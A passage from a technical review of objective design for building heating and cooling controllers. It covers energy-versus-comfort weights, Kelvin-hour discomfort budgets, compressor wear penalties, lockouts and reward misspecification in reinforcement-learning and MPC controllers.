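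reward = −(average over zones of (T − T_target)²) − w_E × E/τ_E

E is the energy used in the time step, and τ_E is the average energy per step that a conventional controller uses in that type of building and climate. The temperature term is unscaled because a difference of 1°C means the same thing everywhere. With w_E = 0.5, using as much energy as the conventional controller adds the same penalty as being 0.7°C away from the target, since 0.7² is about 0.5.

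The normalisation only partly worked. Taboga and colleagues trained controllers with w_E set to 0, 0.5, 1 and 5. In the medium office, higher weights reduced energy use and barely changed the temperature, but in the small office, controllers trained with high weights turned the HVAC off. The team chose 0.5 for the benchmark because it caused no such failure in any of their test buildings.

One likely reason is that τ_E measures how much energy a building normally uses but not how much that energy warms it. Suppose one building would settle 10°C below its target without heating, and another only 2°C below. Cutting the heat by a tenth makes the first building 1°C colder and the second 0.2°C colder, but the energy saving counts equally in the reward. In a steady-state calculation with w_E = 5, the best temperature is 0.25°C below target for the first building and 1.25°C below for the second.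 In the same calculation, a building that would settle 1.5°C below its target without heating gets none.

Researchers mostly choose the weights on energy and comfort by trial and error. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) cites a December 2025 review by Eisuke Togashi that covered 79 RL studies and found 68 reward structures with weights chosen this way. Because the objectives vary so much, readers cannot rank controllers by their reported savings. A large saving may reflect a low weight on comfort.

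A recent deployment shows how informally the energy weight can be chosen. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026) gave energy a weight of 0.5 in a simulated pilot house in Stockholm. They raised it to 0.75 for an occupied house in Madrid because preliminary tests showed lower energy use "without compromising thermal comfort". In the simulated heating season that followed, most rooms stayed within their temperature bands, but one bedroom fell up to 2°C below its lower limit in the coldest months. The penalty used the average violation across zones, so one cold bedroom among several warm rooms added little to it.

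Even the ratio of the two weights may not be enough to reproduce a result. In *Energy Optimization for HVAC Systems in Multi-VAV Open Offices* (2023), raising the comfort factor from 1 to 10 reduced both the violations and the energy savings, while raising the energy factor changed little. Multiplying both factors by the same number also changed the results. The objective included a third goal, smooth operation, which became relatively less important as the other two factors increased. Learning algorithms can also behave differently when all the rewards are larger, even though the best policy is unchanged.

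### Weights that change during operation

A fixed weight penalizes a cold empty room as much as a cold occupied one. The direct remedy is to multiply the weight by the number of people present, so that discomfort adds no penalty when the room is empty. Designers often widen the temperature band for unoccupied hours instead. Shi and Jones (2026), in *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings*, used 21–25°C for occupied hours in their simulations and 16–30°C for the rest. Both methods depend on knowing in advance when people will arrive.

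The weights can also vary with outdoor temperature, as in an RL controller that Wang, Mahdavi and colleagues at the Australian research agency CSIRO tested on two simulated buildings. This is useful with heat pumps, which use more electricity per unit of heat in cold weather. That raises the break-even point, so a fixed weight on comfort that is just high enough on an average day can be too low on the coldest days, and the controller then stops heating when people need it most.

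Manjavacas and colleagues made the weight on energy depend on discomfort by dividing the energy term by √(1 + C), where C is the average comfort violation in °C. Energy counts in full while every room is within its band and counts half when the average violation is 3°C, so the controller incurs a smaller energy penalty for heating a cold house. The drawback of any variable weight is that the designer has to choose a whole curve, usually with no more evidence than for a single number.

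### Limits in place of weights

A constrained objective asks for the lowest energy use that keeps discomfort at or below a limit d. RL can handle this with a Lagrange multiplier, written λ, which takes the place of the weight. The controller learns to maximise

−energy − λ × (discomfort − d)

while a second rule adjusts λ during training:

λ ← λ + η × (estimated discomfort − d), kept between 0 and λ_max

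The step size η controls how fast λ changes. Suppose the limit is 10 K h, η is 0.01 and λ is 1. If the learner estimates that its policy causes 30 K h of discomfort, λ rises to 1.2, and training continues with a larger weight on discomfort. If the estimate later drops to 5 K h, λ falls by 0.05. Ideally, training finds the weight at which discomfort equals the limit, and λ settles there. But the limit applies to an average over all the situations in training, so the controller can still exceed it on a particular night.

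MPC normally handles the band with slack variables. A slack s is the number of degrees by which the plan may leave the band:

lower limit − s ≤ predicted temperature ≤ upper limit + s

The objective then includes the term ρ × s. If ρ is higher than the most energy the building could save per degree-hour of violation, leaving the band never lowers the objective, and the plan is the same as it would be under a strict limit. Control engineers call this an exact penalty. It still works when the house starts the day too cold for any plan to satisfy the band. A solver with a strict limit would then return no plan, while one with slack returns a plan with little violation.

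The penalty has to be linear for this to work. A squared penalty is almost zero for the first hundredth of a degree, so a small violation always improves the overall objective. In the British home, a squared penalty with a weight of 1 would leave the room about 0.035°C below the band, which is harmless, but the error grows as the weight shrinks. Even an exact penalty constrains only the predicted temperature, so the real temperature can leave the band when the model or the weather forecast is wrong.

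### Twelve weights in one simulated house

Earlier comparisons of RL and MPC used one formulation for each method, so it was unclear how much of the difference came from the method. Liebeskind and colleagues therefore tested both formulations with both methods in the same simulated house from BOPTEST, a public set of simulated buildings for comparing controllers. The house represents a 192 m² home in Brussels for a family of five, with a 15 kW heat pump, underfloor heating and no cooling. The controller set the compressor's output every 15 minutes. The comfort band was centred on 22.5°C, and its width varied between test periods, extending 0.5 to 3°C on either side during occupied hours and 3 to 10°C on either side at other times.

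The two learners were soft actor-critic (SAC) and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). Both train one neural network to choose actions and others to estimate the return. For each weight, the team ran 128 trials to tune each learner's settings, then trained five copies for 1.2 million steps each, equivalent to 34 years of operation. The MPC controller used a thermal circuit with five temperatures, fitted to two weeks of data, and planned 24 hours ahead. The results are averages over three 14-day periods outside summer.

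The soft version of the objective used twelve weights from 0.02 to 2. In this house, a weight of 1 is equivalent to 4 kWh of electricity per kelvin-hour (K h), so the weights range from 0.08 to 8 kWh per K h.

At the lowest weights, leaving the heating off minimised the cost that the researchers had specified. The house then accumulated 2,390 K h of discomfort in 14 days, an average of about 7°C outside the band. MPC started heating at a weight somewhere between 0.07 and 0.11, and the learners started at lower weights. Liebeskind and colleagues point out that MPC can weigh energy against comfort only within its 24-hour horizon. Heat stored in the floor and walls has some benefit after the horizon ends, but the plan does not count it.

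Energy use and discomfort changed most between weights of about 0.05 and 0.4. Above that range, extra comfort at first required little additional energy. As the weight increased from 0.375 to 2, the learners' energy use rose by 5% and 9% while their discomfort fell by a factor of about seven. For MPC, energy use rose by 3% and discomfort fell by a factor of 2.2.

The hard version used a weight of 1,000 in MPC, enough for an exact penalty, and a Lagrange multiplier capped at 100 in the learners. The team also trained ordinary weighted learners at 100 for comparison. This table from Liebeskind and colleagues' results adds the electricity used by the whole house in two weeks:

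| Controller | Energy (kWh/m²) | Whole house (kWh) | Discomfort (K h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional PI control | 2.50 | 480 | 59.1 |
| MPC, weight 2 | 2.16 | 415 | 6.5 |
| SAC, weight 2 | 2.11 | 405 | 13.1 |
| DDPG, weight 2 | 2.13 | 409 | 14.3 |
| SAC, weight 100 | 3.10 | 595 | 3.8 |
| DDPG, weight 100 | 2.83 | 543 | 5.2 |
| MPC, hard limit | 2.30 | 442 | 4.3 |
| SAC with multiplier | 2.81 | 540 | 7.5 |
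| DDPG with multiplier | 2.76 | 530 | 12.7 |

At a weight of 2, the three algorithms differed by at most 2% in energy use. Switching to the hard version raised energy use by about 7% for MPC and about 30% for the learning algorithms, and reduced discomfort by between 11% and 43%. Liebeskind and colleagues conclude that the formulation and the weight affect energy use more than the choice of algorithm.

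That conclusion holds for energy use at moderate weights, though even there the learners produced twice as much discomfort as MPC. The algorithm mattered a great deal when the objective required near-perfect comfort. SAC at a weight of 100 produced about as little discomfort as the hard-limited MPC but used 35% more electricity. MPC also had better information, including exact forecasts of the heat that people and appliances would give off. MPC generally reached better trade-offs in the two cold test periods, while SAC did in the mildest one.

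The same weight can also produce different trade-offs between energy and comfort under different algorithms. In the experiment by Liebeskind and colleagues, the differences were largest at weights below 0.16. Ziadi and colleagues also used the same reward formula to train two controllers, one with SAC and the other with proximal policy optimization (PPO), another common algorithm. PPO kept the zones more comfortable but saved only 2.4% of the energy, less than a tenth of SAC's saving. A designer who changes the learning algorithm should therefore expect to retune the weight.

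Every controller with a hard limit still violated it. They all did much better than conventional control, mainly because they had advance information about when the comfort band would narrow and could start heating beforehand. The conventional controller could not, and half of the discomfort under conventional control occurred within two hours of a change in the band.

The experiment covered one building in one climate, without cooling and with exact weather forecasts. The researchers warn that forecast errors may affect the two formulations differently. The errors would probably do more harm under a strict limit, since a controller that must never leave the band has to keep a margin for every error.

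### Why the multiplier ran to its cap

In all ten training runs with a multiplier, λ climbed to its maximum of 100 and stayed there because the researchers had set the discomfort limit d to zero. Discomfort cannot be negative, so the bracketed term in the update rule, estimated discomfort minus d, could raise λ but never lower it.

The multiplier could have stopped rising only if discomfort had reached exactly zero. No policy could achieve this, because some training periods began with the house already outside its temperature band, and the house had no cooling for when it was too warm.

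The learners ended up with a weight of 100, equivalent to 400 kWh per K h. The house used only slightly more than 400 kWh of electricity in two weeks under MPC with a weight of 2. The cap was also arbitrary, and the 30% increase in energy use depends on it. A discomfort limit slightly above zero would have let the multiplier settle, but the designer would then have to decide how much discomfort to allow.

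### What a Kelvin-hour costs

Dividing the extra energy by the discomfort avoided gives the energy needed at each point to avoid one kelvin-hour (K h) of discomfort. For weights between 0.05 and 0.4, Liebeskind and colleagues found values of 0.0004 to 0.003 kWh/m² per K h, or roughly 0.08 to 0.6 kWh per K h in a 192 m² house. For weights between 0.375 and 2, the value rose to as much as 0.034 kWh/m² per K h, or 6.5 kWh per K h in the same house.

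In MPC, going from a weight of 2 to the hard limit used an extra 0.069 kWh/m² for each K h of discomfort avoided, or about 13 kWh for the house. At an assumed €0.30 per kWh, avoiding one degree of discomfort for one hour cost about €4 at this end of the range and as little as 2 cents at the other. For the learners, the final step used an extra 25 kWh per K h with SAC and 75 kWh per K h with DDPG.

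The totals for MPC were small. Over two weeks, the hard limit used an extra 27 kWh and avoided about 2 K h, equivalent to four hours at half a degree below the band. Few households would notice the improvement, and many would rather not pay for it. At the low end of the range, avoiding a degree-hour cost 2 cents, which almost anyone would probably pay. A low weight therefore saves little money per degree-hour and risks a cold house, so if a designer has to guess, guessing too high is safer than guessing too low, at least until the price starts to climb steeply.

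### Budgets in Kelvin-hours

A resident cannot tell whether a weight of 0.4 will make the house comfortable, so Shi and Jones let the user limit total discomfort instead. The budget, α, is the average number of kelvin-hours of discomfort allowed per 15-minute step. A budget of 0.02 K h per step allows 1.9 K h a day, or an average of 0.08°C outside the comfort band.

The controller keeps a running balance:

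balance = α × (number of steps so far) − (K h of violation so far)

An unspent balance relaxes the band and an overspent one tightens it. With Shi and Jones's settings, the relaxation in degrees equals the balance in K h minus a safety margin, up to a maximum of 1°C in simulation and 0.5°C in a real home. They calculated the margin from the model's past prediction errors.

Suppose the lower limit is 21°C and the margin is 0.3°C. At the start the balance is zero, so the controller plans to stay above 21.3°C. After a full day without violations the balance is 1.9 K h, which would relax the limit by 1.6°C, but the relaxation is capped at 1°C, so the controller plans for at least 20°C. As the room spends time below 21°C, the balance shrinks and the planned minimum rises again. The optimiser still has a slack variable with a fixed weight so that it can always find a plan, but the user never has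 to set the weight.

In simulations of the Brussels house that Liebeskind and colleagues used, budgets of 0.02 and 0.05 produced average violations of 0.0198 and 0.0496. Average violations also stayed close to the budget with three other prediction models, including a neural network. The largest gap occurred with noisy sensors and poor weather forecasts, when a budget of 0.05 produced an average violation of 0.043. Ordinary MPC with a slack weight could reach similar averages, but only after trial and error, and its results varied more between runs.

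Most of the savings came without accepting more discomfort. With a budget of 0.005, the controller used 31.9% less energy than the house's default control, with 36% less discomfort. Increasing the budget tenfold, to 0.05, raised the saving only to 35.7%. The default control was also easy to improve on because it kept the house at 20.5°C when nobody was home, although the band allowed 16°C. Liebeskind and colleagues compared their controllers with a baseline that did follow the band, and MPC with a weight of 2 saved about 14%. The test periods and bands differed, so the choice of baseline may explain only part of the gap between the two sets of savings.

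Separate budgets also worked for separate rooms. In a simulated two-zone flat in Milan with one shared heat pump, Shi and Jones gave the zones discomfort budgets of 0.02 and 0.05, and the zones finished just under them, at 0.0194 and 0.0491. A household could use this to keep a baby's bedroom comfortable while letting the temperature in a hallway vary more. A controller with a single weight on average discomfort could favour the hallway instead if the bedroom were more expensive to heat.

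The field test took place in an occupied Swiss house with underfloor heating, in three runs of six days each. With budgets of 0.015 and 0.030, the measured values were 0.0145 and 0.0278. These two runs show that the controller can stay near a chosen budget in a real home, at least for a few days. The third run, with a budget of 0.050, reached only 0.0284 because the weather was so mild that the house hardly cooled even with the heating almost off. The weather differed between runs, so the test does not show how much energy the budget saved.

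A controller can stay within its budget and still make occupants uncomfortable. In Shi and Jones's formula, the unused balance never expires, so a long mild spell can build up a large surplus. After 30 days without violations, a budget of 0.02 leaves 58 K h unspent, enough for the controller to hold a permanently occupied home 1°C below its band for about two and a half days. None of the tests lasted longer than two weeks, so they would not have revealed this. Limiting how much balance can carry over would be a simple fix.

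Empty hours cause a milder version of the problem. In the Brussels simulation, the wide daytime band made violations unlikely while the family was out, but the budget kept growing. The family was home for about 61% of the week, so an average of 0.08°C over all hours means about 0.13°C over the hours they were home. The budget also counts violations that the heating did not cause, such as the brief temperature drop when someone in the Swiss house opened a window.

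### Who should choose

Researchers currently choose most weights, and their interests differ from those of the people who live with the result. A tenant who pays for heating may accept a cooler room to save money. In an office, the owner pays for the energy and the workers bear all of the discomfort.

The form of the objective determines who can help decide the trade-off between energy and comfort. Only someone with access to the simulation can tell what a weight of 0.4 will do. A Kelvin-hour budget is easier to check afterwards, though most people would still need it put in terms like "up to half a degree too cool for four hours a day". Shi and Jones define the user as whoever is responsible for setting such limits, which could be a resident or a building's operations team, so in an office the definition leaves out the occupants.

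Another approach is to calculate the options before choosing one. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a zone controller that first finds a Pareto set, the solutions whose energy use cannot be reduced without worsening comfort. It then selects one by social-welfare criteria, which are rules for combining the interests of several parties. Rooms respond slowly enough to leave several minutes for the search. An engineer could also show occupants a few points from this set, with the cost and expected temperatures for each, and let them pick.

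### Hard limits or soft ones

The best argument for hard limits is that some outcomes, such as frozen pipes or a dangerously cold bedroom, should not be traded for a lower bill. Under a weighted sum, any temperature is acceptable if heating is expensive enough, and the unheated Brussels house shows the possible result. Unlike a weight, a limit also carries over between buildings, because 18°C means the same in a leaky house as in a well-insulated one. Setting a limit for each room protects the person in the worst room, whose discomfort an average could hide.

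One argument for soft limits is that no controller can always keep a hard one. An open window or an undersized heat pump can make the temperature band impossible to hold, and the software then needs a rule for choosing among bad options, which usually includes a weight, whether or not it is called one. The "hard" controllers in the Brussels house were soft controllers with very large weights, and the designer's choice of cap determined how much energy the learners used. Strict limits also require avoiding the Kelvin-hours of discomfort that take the most energy to prevent, including many that occupants would not notice.

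Guaranteeing comfort can also require putting less weight on saving energy. To get a mathematical certificate that their PPO controller would keep every simulated zone between 20°C and 26°C, Ziadi and colleagues had to retrain it with a comfort weight of 0.99, because controllers with more weight on energy operated too close to the limits to pass. The certificate relies on estimates from simulation data of how fast the building's temperature can change, so it may not hold if those estimates are wrong.

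A controller can combine the two kinds of limit, using a wide outer limit with an exact penalty for safety and a budget or moderate weight for the narrower band inside it. Shi and Jones's controller partly does this, because its maximum relaxation stops it from planning temperatures more than 1°C outside the normal band for the sake of savings, however large the unspent balance. Engineers and building codes should set the outer limit, and occupants can reasonably set the budget inside it.

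## Equipment wear in the objective

An objective that combines only energy and discomfort does not penalize damage to equipment. A controller can do well on both while starting and stopping a heat pump every few minutes. This pattern, called short cycling, wears out the heat pump early and makes it less efficient.

### What wears out

Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2026), in *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle*, describe the number of starts as a primary cause of compressor wear and failure. Each start also wastes energy, because a heat pump runs inefficiently until its refrigerant, oil and pressures have settled. A single-speed heat pump can meet a partial load only by switching on and off, whereas an inverter-driven one can vary its compressor speed and avoid many starts by running longer at low power.

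Large plants add and remove chillers as the load changes, which engineers call staging. If the load hovers around the level at which a second chiller starts, that chiller may start and stop repeatedly, which shortens its life. Constant small adjustments also shorten the lives of valves and dampers, which wear as they move.

Electric backup heaters have no compressor, but the relays that switch them wear out. In the Indiana house, Mulayim and colleagues used an MPC objective that discouraged backup heat by charging $0.80 per kW for the highest power planned over the next day. But once a plan includes one hour of backup heat, a second hour at the same power doesn't increase the charge, so the charge does little to limit how often the heaters switch.

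Figures for safe cycling that apply across manufacturers are scarce. *An Online Machine Learning Multi-resolution Optimization Framework for Energy System Design* (2026) required a heat pump to stay on for at least 30 minutes and off for at least 10, and a gas boiler to stay on for at least 15. These times were based on engineering judgment. Ahmed and colleagues use a rating of about 150,000 starts for a representative heat pump compressor. The heat pump limits are reasonably consistent with this rating, since 40-minute cycles allow at most 36 starts a day, and at that rate the compressor would reach 150,000 starts in about 21 heating seasons of 200 days.

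### Why rapid switching can be the cheapest plan

Suppose the British home from the first section has a single-speed heat pump that delivers either 6 kW of heat or none, with a coefficient of performance of 3, and that electricity costs €0.30 per kWh. It is 5°C outside, and the comfort band starts at 20°C. At 20°C indoors, the home loses 3.15 kW of heat, so the heat pump has to run 52.5% of the time to hold that temperature. The home warms by 0.44°C an hour while the heat pump runs and cools by 0.48°C an hour while it is off.

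If the heat pump starts once an hour, the temperature moves between 20°C and 20.23°C. On average the home is 0.115°C warmer than it needs to be, which uses an extra 0.19 kWh of electricity a day. Shorter cycles keep the temperature closer to 20°C and waste less. If the controller makes a decision every five minutes, the plan that uses the least electricity starts the heat pump about 137 times a day and wastes only 0.03 kWh.

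The saving is tiny, but nothing in the objective offsets it, so a better optimiser will switch equipment on and off more often. An objective that penalises every deviation from a target temperature also encourages frequent switching, because short cycles reduce the deviations. The problem is worse if the simulator leaves out start-up losses, because the energy term then excludes even the electricity wasted at each start.

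### What a start costs

Dividing the price of a new compressor by its rated number of starts gives a cost per start. Ahmed and colleagues assume a replacement cost of about €2,000:

cost per start = €2,000 / 150,000 = €0.0133

In the British home, N starts a day then have a daily cost, in euros, of

1.39/N + 0.0133 × N

The first term is the electricity wasted by letting the home get warmer than 20°C, and the second is compressor wear. Increasing compressor starts from 24 to 137 a day saves about 5 cents of electricity but adds €1.51 of wear. The total is lowest at about ten starts a day, when the temperature varies by roughly half a degree. An eleventh start would save 1.27 cents of electricity but add 1.33 cents of wear.

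This calculation assumes that the compressor eventually fails because of starts. At ten starts a day, 150,000 starts would take 75 heating seasons, and something else would almost certainly fail first. At 137 a day, they would take five and a half seasons. A flat price per start therefore overstates the cost of slow cycling. It may also understate the cost of restarting a compressor that has just stopped. Ahmed and colleagues add a surcharge for this when two starts are less than an hour apart.

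### Random choices

Random exploration also adds equipment starts. Suppose the best plan is to leave a heat pump on all day, and the controller decides every five minutes. If 5% of its decisions are random choices between on and off, the heat pump will start about seven extra times a day. At 30%, it will start about 37 extra times. In *Designing reinforcement learning algorithms for building HVAC control*, Guo, Ham and colleagues (2025) kept the exploration rate at or above 30% while training one of their controllers, but they trained it in a simulator, where extra starts do no damage.

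Some controllers keep making random choices after training. In *Go Beyond Black-box Policies*, An, Ding and Du (2024) ran an existing model-based RL controller ten times through a simulated day with the same weather and occupancy. At one point in the day, it had a more than 10% chance of choosing the lowest heating setpoint, 15°C, and a more than 10% chance of choosing the highest, 22°C. The controller planned by generating random sequences of setpoints, predicting the result of each and carrying out the first step of the best one. A sequence can be the best because of its later steps, so its first step is largely left to chance.

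An and colleagues did not count equipment starts, and some of the scatter in setpoints may have been harmless. In a room at 20°C, moving between setpoints of 15°C and 18°C leaves the heating off, while moving between 15°C and 22°C turns it on and off. To remove the scatter, they trained a decision tree, a fixed set of if-then rules, on the setpoint that the random planner chose most often in each situation. The tree always produces the same setpoint from the same inputs.

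Later results show that a controller can switch too much even without randomness. Guo and colleagues simulated a deep Q-network, a neural-network version of Q-learning that chooses from a fixed list of actions. It could set the outdoor-air damper to 20%, 47%, 73% or 100% open. If the best opening is 60%, such a controller may alternate between 47% and 73%, and the simulated damper did move back and forth like this. A second learner that could choose any opening gave steadier control. Decision trees could have the same problem when a temperature repeatedly crosses one of their thresholds.

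### Penalties on changes in action

The simplest remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the action a differs from the previous one. Three common versions are

squared: λ × (a_t − a_{t−1})²
linear: λ × |a_t − a_{t−1}|
logarithmic: λ × log(1 + |a_t − a_{t−1}|)

The squared, linear and logarithmic penalties weight large changes differently. When a fan goes from off to its third speed, the squared penalty is 9λ if the change happens at once and 3λ in total if it happens one speed at a time. The linear penalty is 3λ either way. The logarithmic penalty is lower for the single jump, at 1.4λ compared with 2.1λ for the three steps.

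Yang and colleagues tested the linear and logarithmic versions on ten controllers in a simulated seven-zone office in Hebei, China. Each controller set seven fans to off, low, medium or high every five minutes. The researchers measured fluctuation by squaring each fan's change in speed setting and adding up the results, so a score of 7 would correspond to every fan moving by one setting at every decision. These are four of the results without and with the linear penalty:

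| Controller | Fluctuation | Energy (kWh) | PPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC | 10.4 → 4.4 | 156.8 → 171.1 | 13.5% → 16.0% |
| PPO | 9.8 → 4.0 | 154.8 → 159.7 | 12.4% → 13.6% |
| DreamerV3 | 8.4 → 4.2 | 149.4 → 155.0 | 9.9% → 12.8% |
| The team's own controller | 6.9 → 2.1 | 138.0 → 137.6 | 7.1% → 7.2% |

The penalty cut fluctuation by half or more in nearly every case. It also raised energy use by 3% to 9% for all nine existing controllers and increased discomfort for eight of them, as one would expect if they responded more slowly. The team's own controller lost almost nothing on either measure. It predicts what will happen if the fans stay as they are and compares every other action with that, which probably helps it avoid changes that achieve little.

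*Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey, 2026) penalizes a longer pattern of actions:

λ × (a_t − 3a_{t−1} + 3a_{t−2} − a_{t−3})²

This formula gives a steady ramp no penalty. Switching on once and staying on incurs a total penalty of 6λ, while alternating between on and off incurs 16λ at every step. The controller needs its last three actions as inputs because the penalty on the next action depends on them. In a simulated two-zone building, the method reduced equipment switching by 60%. But the penalty can hurt performance. On one standard benchmark, a simulated running robot, the average reward fell from 1,052 to 725.

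None of these penalties measures compressor starts directly. Under the squared penalty, dropping from 20% power to zero and returning to 20% incurs a penalty of only 0.08λ, even though the compressor has to restart, compared with 0.36λ for going from 30% to 90% without a start.

### Charging for each start

A cost per start targets the wear itself. With d = 1 when the compressor is on and d = 0 when it is off, the penalty is

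c × max(d_t − d_{t−1}, 0)

which equals c when the compressor starts and zero at every other step. Ahmed and colleagues added this term, with c = €0.0133, to a reward that already included electricity cost and discomfort. They trained two learners, SAC and PPO, on a fast approximate model and tested them on the simulated Brussels house from the previous section over two 14-day periods.

| Controller | Starts per day, coldest period | Starts per day, typical period |
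|---|---|---|
| Conventional control | 1.07 | 1.50 |
| SAC | 0 | 0 |
| PPO | 4.29 | 2.64 |

With the same reward, SAC kept the compressor running throughout and varied its power, while PPO mostly alternated between off and full power. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the difference to the learning algorithms. SAC receives a bonus during training for varying its actions, which steers it away from the two extremes.

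The experiment is weak evidence that the wear term itself worked. All the runs gave the term the same weight, so there is no run without it for comparison. Its influence was also small, since the objective penalized one start only as much as 48 seconds at one degree outside the comfort band.

SAC also benefited because any command above 0.1% of full power counted as "on". Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge this and note that real inverter heat pumps cannot run steadily below about 10% to 20%. SAC's average command in the typical period was 9.8%, so even a heat pump with a 10% minimum would have had to switch off at times to deliver the same heat.

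The paper's cost comparison also appears to contain a unit error. It reports that SAC's extra electricity cost €0.10 over the two coldest weeks, less than the €0.20 of wear that SAC avoided. But the conventional controller's bill is based on about 3.5 kWh for the two weeks, an average of 10 watts, which is too little to heat a house. BOPTEST reports energy and cost per square metre, so for the full 192 m² floor area the extra electricity cost about €20. Avoided wear alone would justify that only if each start cost about €1.33. The extra electricity did improve comfort substantially, reducing discomfort from 8.4 to 0.8 K h.

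Designers can also leave some equipment starts unpenalized. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025), which deals with industrial compressed air, gives each fixed-speed compressor an hourly switching allowance based on its manufacturer's limit. The allowance refills gradually, and the learner is penalized only for exceeding it. This avoids penalizing slow cycling that does little harm, but it gives the learner no incentive to stay below the allowance.

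In MPC, a cost per start makes planning harder because each machine is either on or off, and the possible combinations multiply quickly with more machines and time steps. *Real-Time Nonlinear Mixed-Integer Model Predictive Control With Horizon-Tail Relaxations* (2026) included a switching cost for three simulated chillers. With the later part of each plan simplified, the calculation ran about 17 times faster than with an existing method and gave a slightly lower total cost. Rule-based control needed much less computing, but its combined running and switching cost was about 2.5 times that of the best optimised controller.

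### Minimum times and longer intervals

A minimum on-time forbids short runs outright. *Bi-level Model Predictive Control for Energy-aware Integrated Product Pricing and Production Scheduling* (2025) gives a version for factory machines that works equally well for compressors. If s_t = 1 when a machine starts at step t, and it has to run for n steps, the constraint is

d_{t+j} ≥ s_t for j = 0, 1, …, n − 1

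A matching constraint sets the minimum off-time. The minimum on-time can cause heating or cooling that nobody needs. *Holding the Cold* (2026), a study of industrial refrigeration, notes that running a compressor at full power for its whole minimum on-time typically cools the rooms more than necessary. The stored cold lets the compressor stay off for longer afterwards, so not all of the extra cooling is wasted. In the British home on a 5°C day, 30 minutes of heating raises the temperature by only 0.2°C, but a lightweight building with an oversized heat pump would overshoot by more.

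Deciding less often also limits switching. A controller that must hold each command for Δt hours can start a machine at most 24/(2Δt) times a day, which is 144 times with five-minute intervals and 24 times with half-hour ones. Manjavacas and colleagues tried intervals as short as five minutes in their simulated pilot house and found no substantial improvement in performance. They chose 30 minutes for the occupied house in Madrid to protect the heat pump. Underfloor heating responds so slowly that the longer interval did little harm, but it did delay corrections. When a valve's wireless relay lost its connection, the valve could miss a command and stay in the wrong position until the next decision.

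A longer interval between commands restricts only the learned controller. If that controller sends a target temperature to a thermostat, the heat pump's own controls can still start and stop the compressor several times before the next command.

### Lockouts outside the learner's reach

A device-level lockout applies minimum times after the learner has made its choice:

applied command = on, if the machine started less than T_on ago
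applied command = off, if it stopped less than T_off ago
applied command = the learner's command, otherwise

Enforcing equipment limits outside the agent, instead of including them in the reward, protects the equipment even if the objective is wrong or the agent is exploring. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe this approach for requirements in general.

However, the lockout may change a command without the change appearing in the learner's data. If the learner turns a heat pump off ten minutes after it started, for example, a 30-minute lockout keeps it running. The home keeps warming up and using electricity, and the data record both effects under "off". Over time, the learner's estimates for "on" and "off" become less distinct. The remedy is to record the command that the machine actually received and to include the time since the last switch among the learner's inputs. *What price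 to pay?* (2025) does the first for an MPC controller whose heat pump has a minimum operating power, by feeding the altered command back into the prediction model.

A lockout also adds no cost to switching within its limits. With a minimum of 30 minutes on and 10 minutes off, and still no wear term, the cheapest plan for the British home has about 25 starts a day, compared with about ten when each start costs €0.0133. It is safest to use both a lockout to prevent damage and a cost per start to discourage the switching that the lockout allows.

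### How often designers leave wear out

Ahmed and colleagues write that RL studies rarely measure cycling and almost never optimise it. There seems to be no systematic count, but several rewards omit wear. Those used by Ziadi and colleagues, An and colleagues, and *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling* (2025) contain only energy and thermal comfort. Guo and colleagues added humidity to the reward in their simulations, but not wear. The reward that Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues present as representative has no wear term either.

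Researchers may omit wear partly because they reuse existing rewards. The urban climate study adapted its reward from Sinergym, a toolkit that connects RL to building simulations. Yang and colleagues also followed Sinergym's reward in a separate data-centre test, where they left out the smoothness penalty they had used in the office.

Leaving wear out of the objective matters less when the manufacturer's controls operate the compressor, as they did in the Indiana house. Even then, a learned controller can cause extra starts by changing the setpoint often, and field trials give little evidence of whether this happens. Manjavacas and colleagues ran their controller in the Madrid house for about two weeks. The supply water stayed near 34°C, and they suggest that this steady operation could extend the heat pump's life. They did not report how often the compressor started, and they leave a penalty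 on starts to future work.

Field trials have also been short. Mulayim and colleagues counted only 43 days of peer-reviewed residential RL tests before their own month-long trial. Equipment will seldom wear out in that time, so researchers would need to log compressor starts and valve movements to find out whether a learned controller speeds up wear.

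## Documented cases of misspecified objectives

Reward misspecification occurs when the written objective differs from the intended one, so a controller can score well while serving people badly. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues write that an RL agent maximises its reward "exactly as written". If nothing in a heat pump's objective penalises wear, a controller that starts the pump 137 times a day is following that objective correctly. Bad behaviour alone does not show that the objective is wrong, because a badly trained controller with a good objective can behave just as badly.

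### A test for the objective

The objective is at fault if a perfect optimiser of it, with accurate sensors and an accurate model of the building, would still do the unwanted thing. Suppose staff arrive at 8 a.m. and find their office at 17°C. There are several possible explanations:

- The formula counts discomfort only from 9 a.m. A perfect optimiser would also leave the office cold at 8, so the objective is misspecified.
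- The formula counts discomfort from 8 a.m., but the controller never learned to start heating at 5. This is poor training.
- The controller learned in a simulator whose walls held heat for too long. Its plan was the best one in the simulator but not in the building, so the model is wrong.
- The thermometer hangs above a radiator and reads 21°C. This is a faulty measurement.
- The owner saw the likely temperatures and accepted a cold half-hour to save money. A perfect optimiser would do the same, but this is a deliberate trade-off. (The staff may still object to it.)

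To check whether a learned controller behaves badly because of poor training, an engineer can write a simple policy that does what occupants want and score it with the controller's objective. If the simple policy scores higher than the learned controller, training is at fault. If the learned controller scores higher but leaves occupants worse off, the fault is in the objective or the simulator, and a more accurate simulator or a trial in the building can show which.

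*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, in which a reward is "hackable" if optimising it can reduce the true reward. Most practical rewards are hackable to some degree, so it matters how much harm the gap between the two rewards does under conditions a building actually meets.

### A mild July day in an office simulator

The most detailed audit of a building benchmark is by Li and Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying the Energy Floor*. They examined sbsim, a simulator that Google researchers calibrated to a two-storey office in Mountain View, California, with 126 zones. The controller chooses the temperatures of the supply air and the hot water every five minutes. Its default reward is

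reward = 0.2 × comfort − 0.4 × energy cost − 0.4 × carbon

Comfort runs from −1 (worst) to 0 (perfect). Energy cost and carbon emissions are fractions of their values when the plant runs at full capacity.

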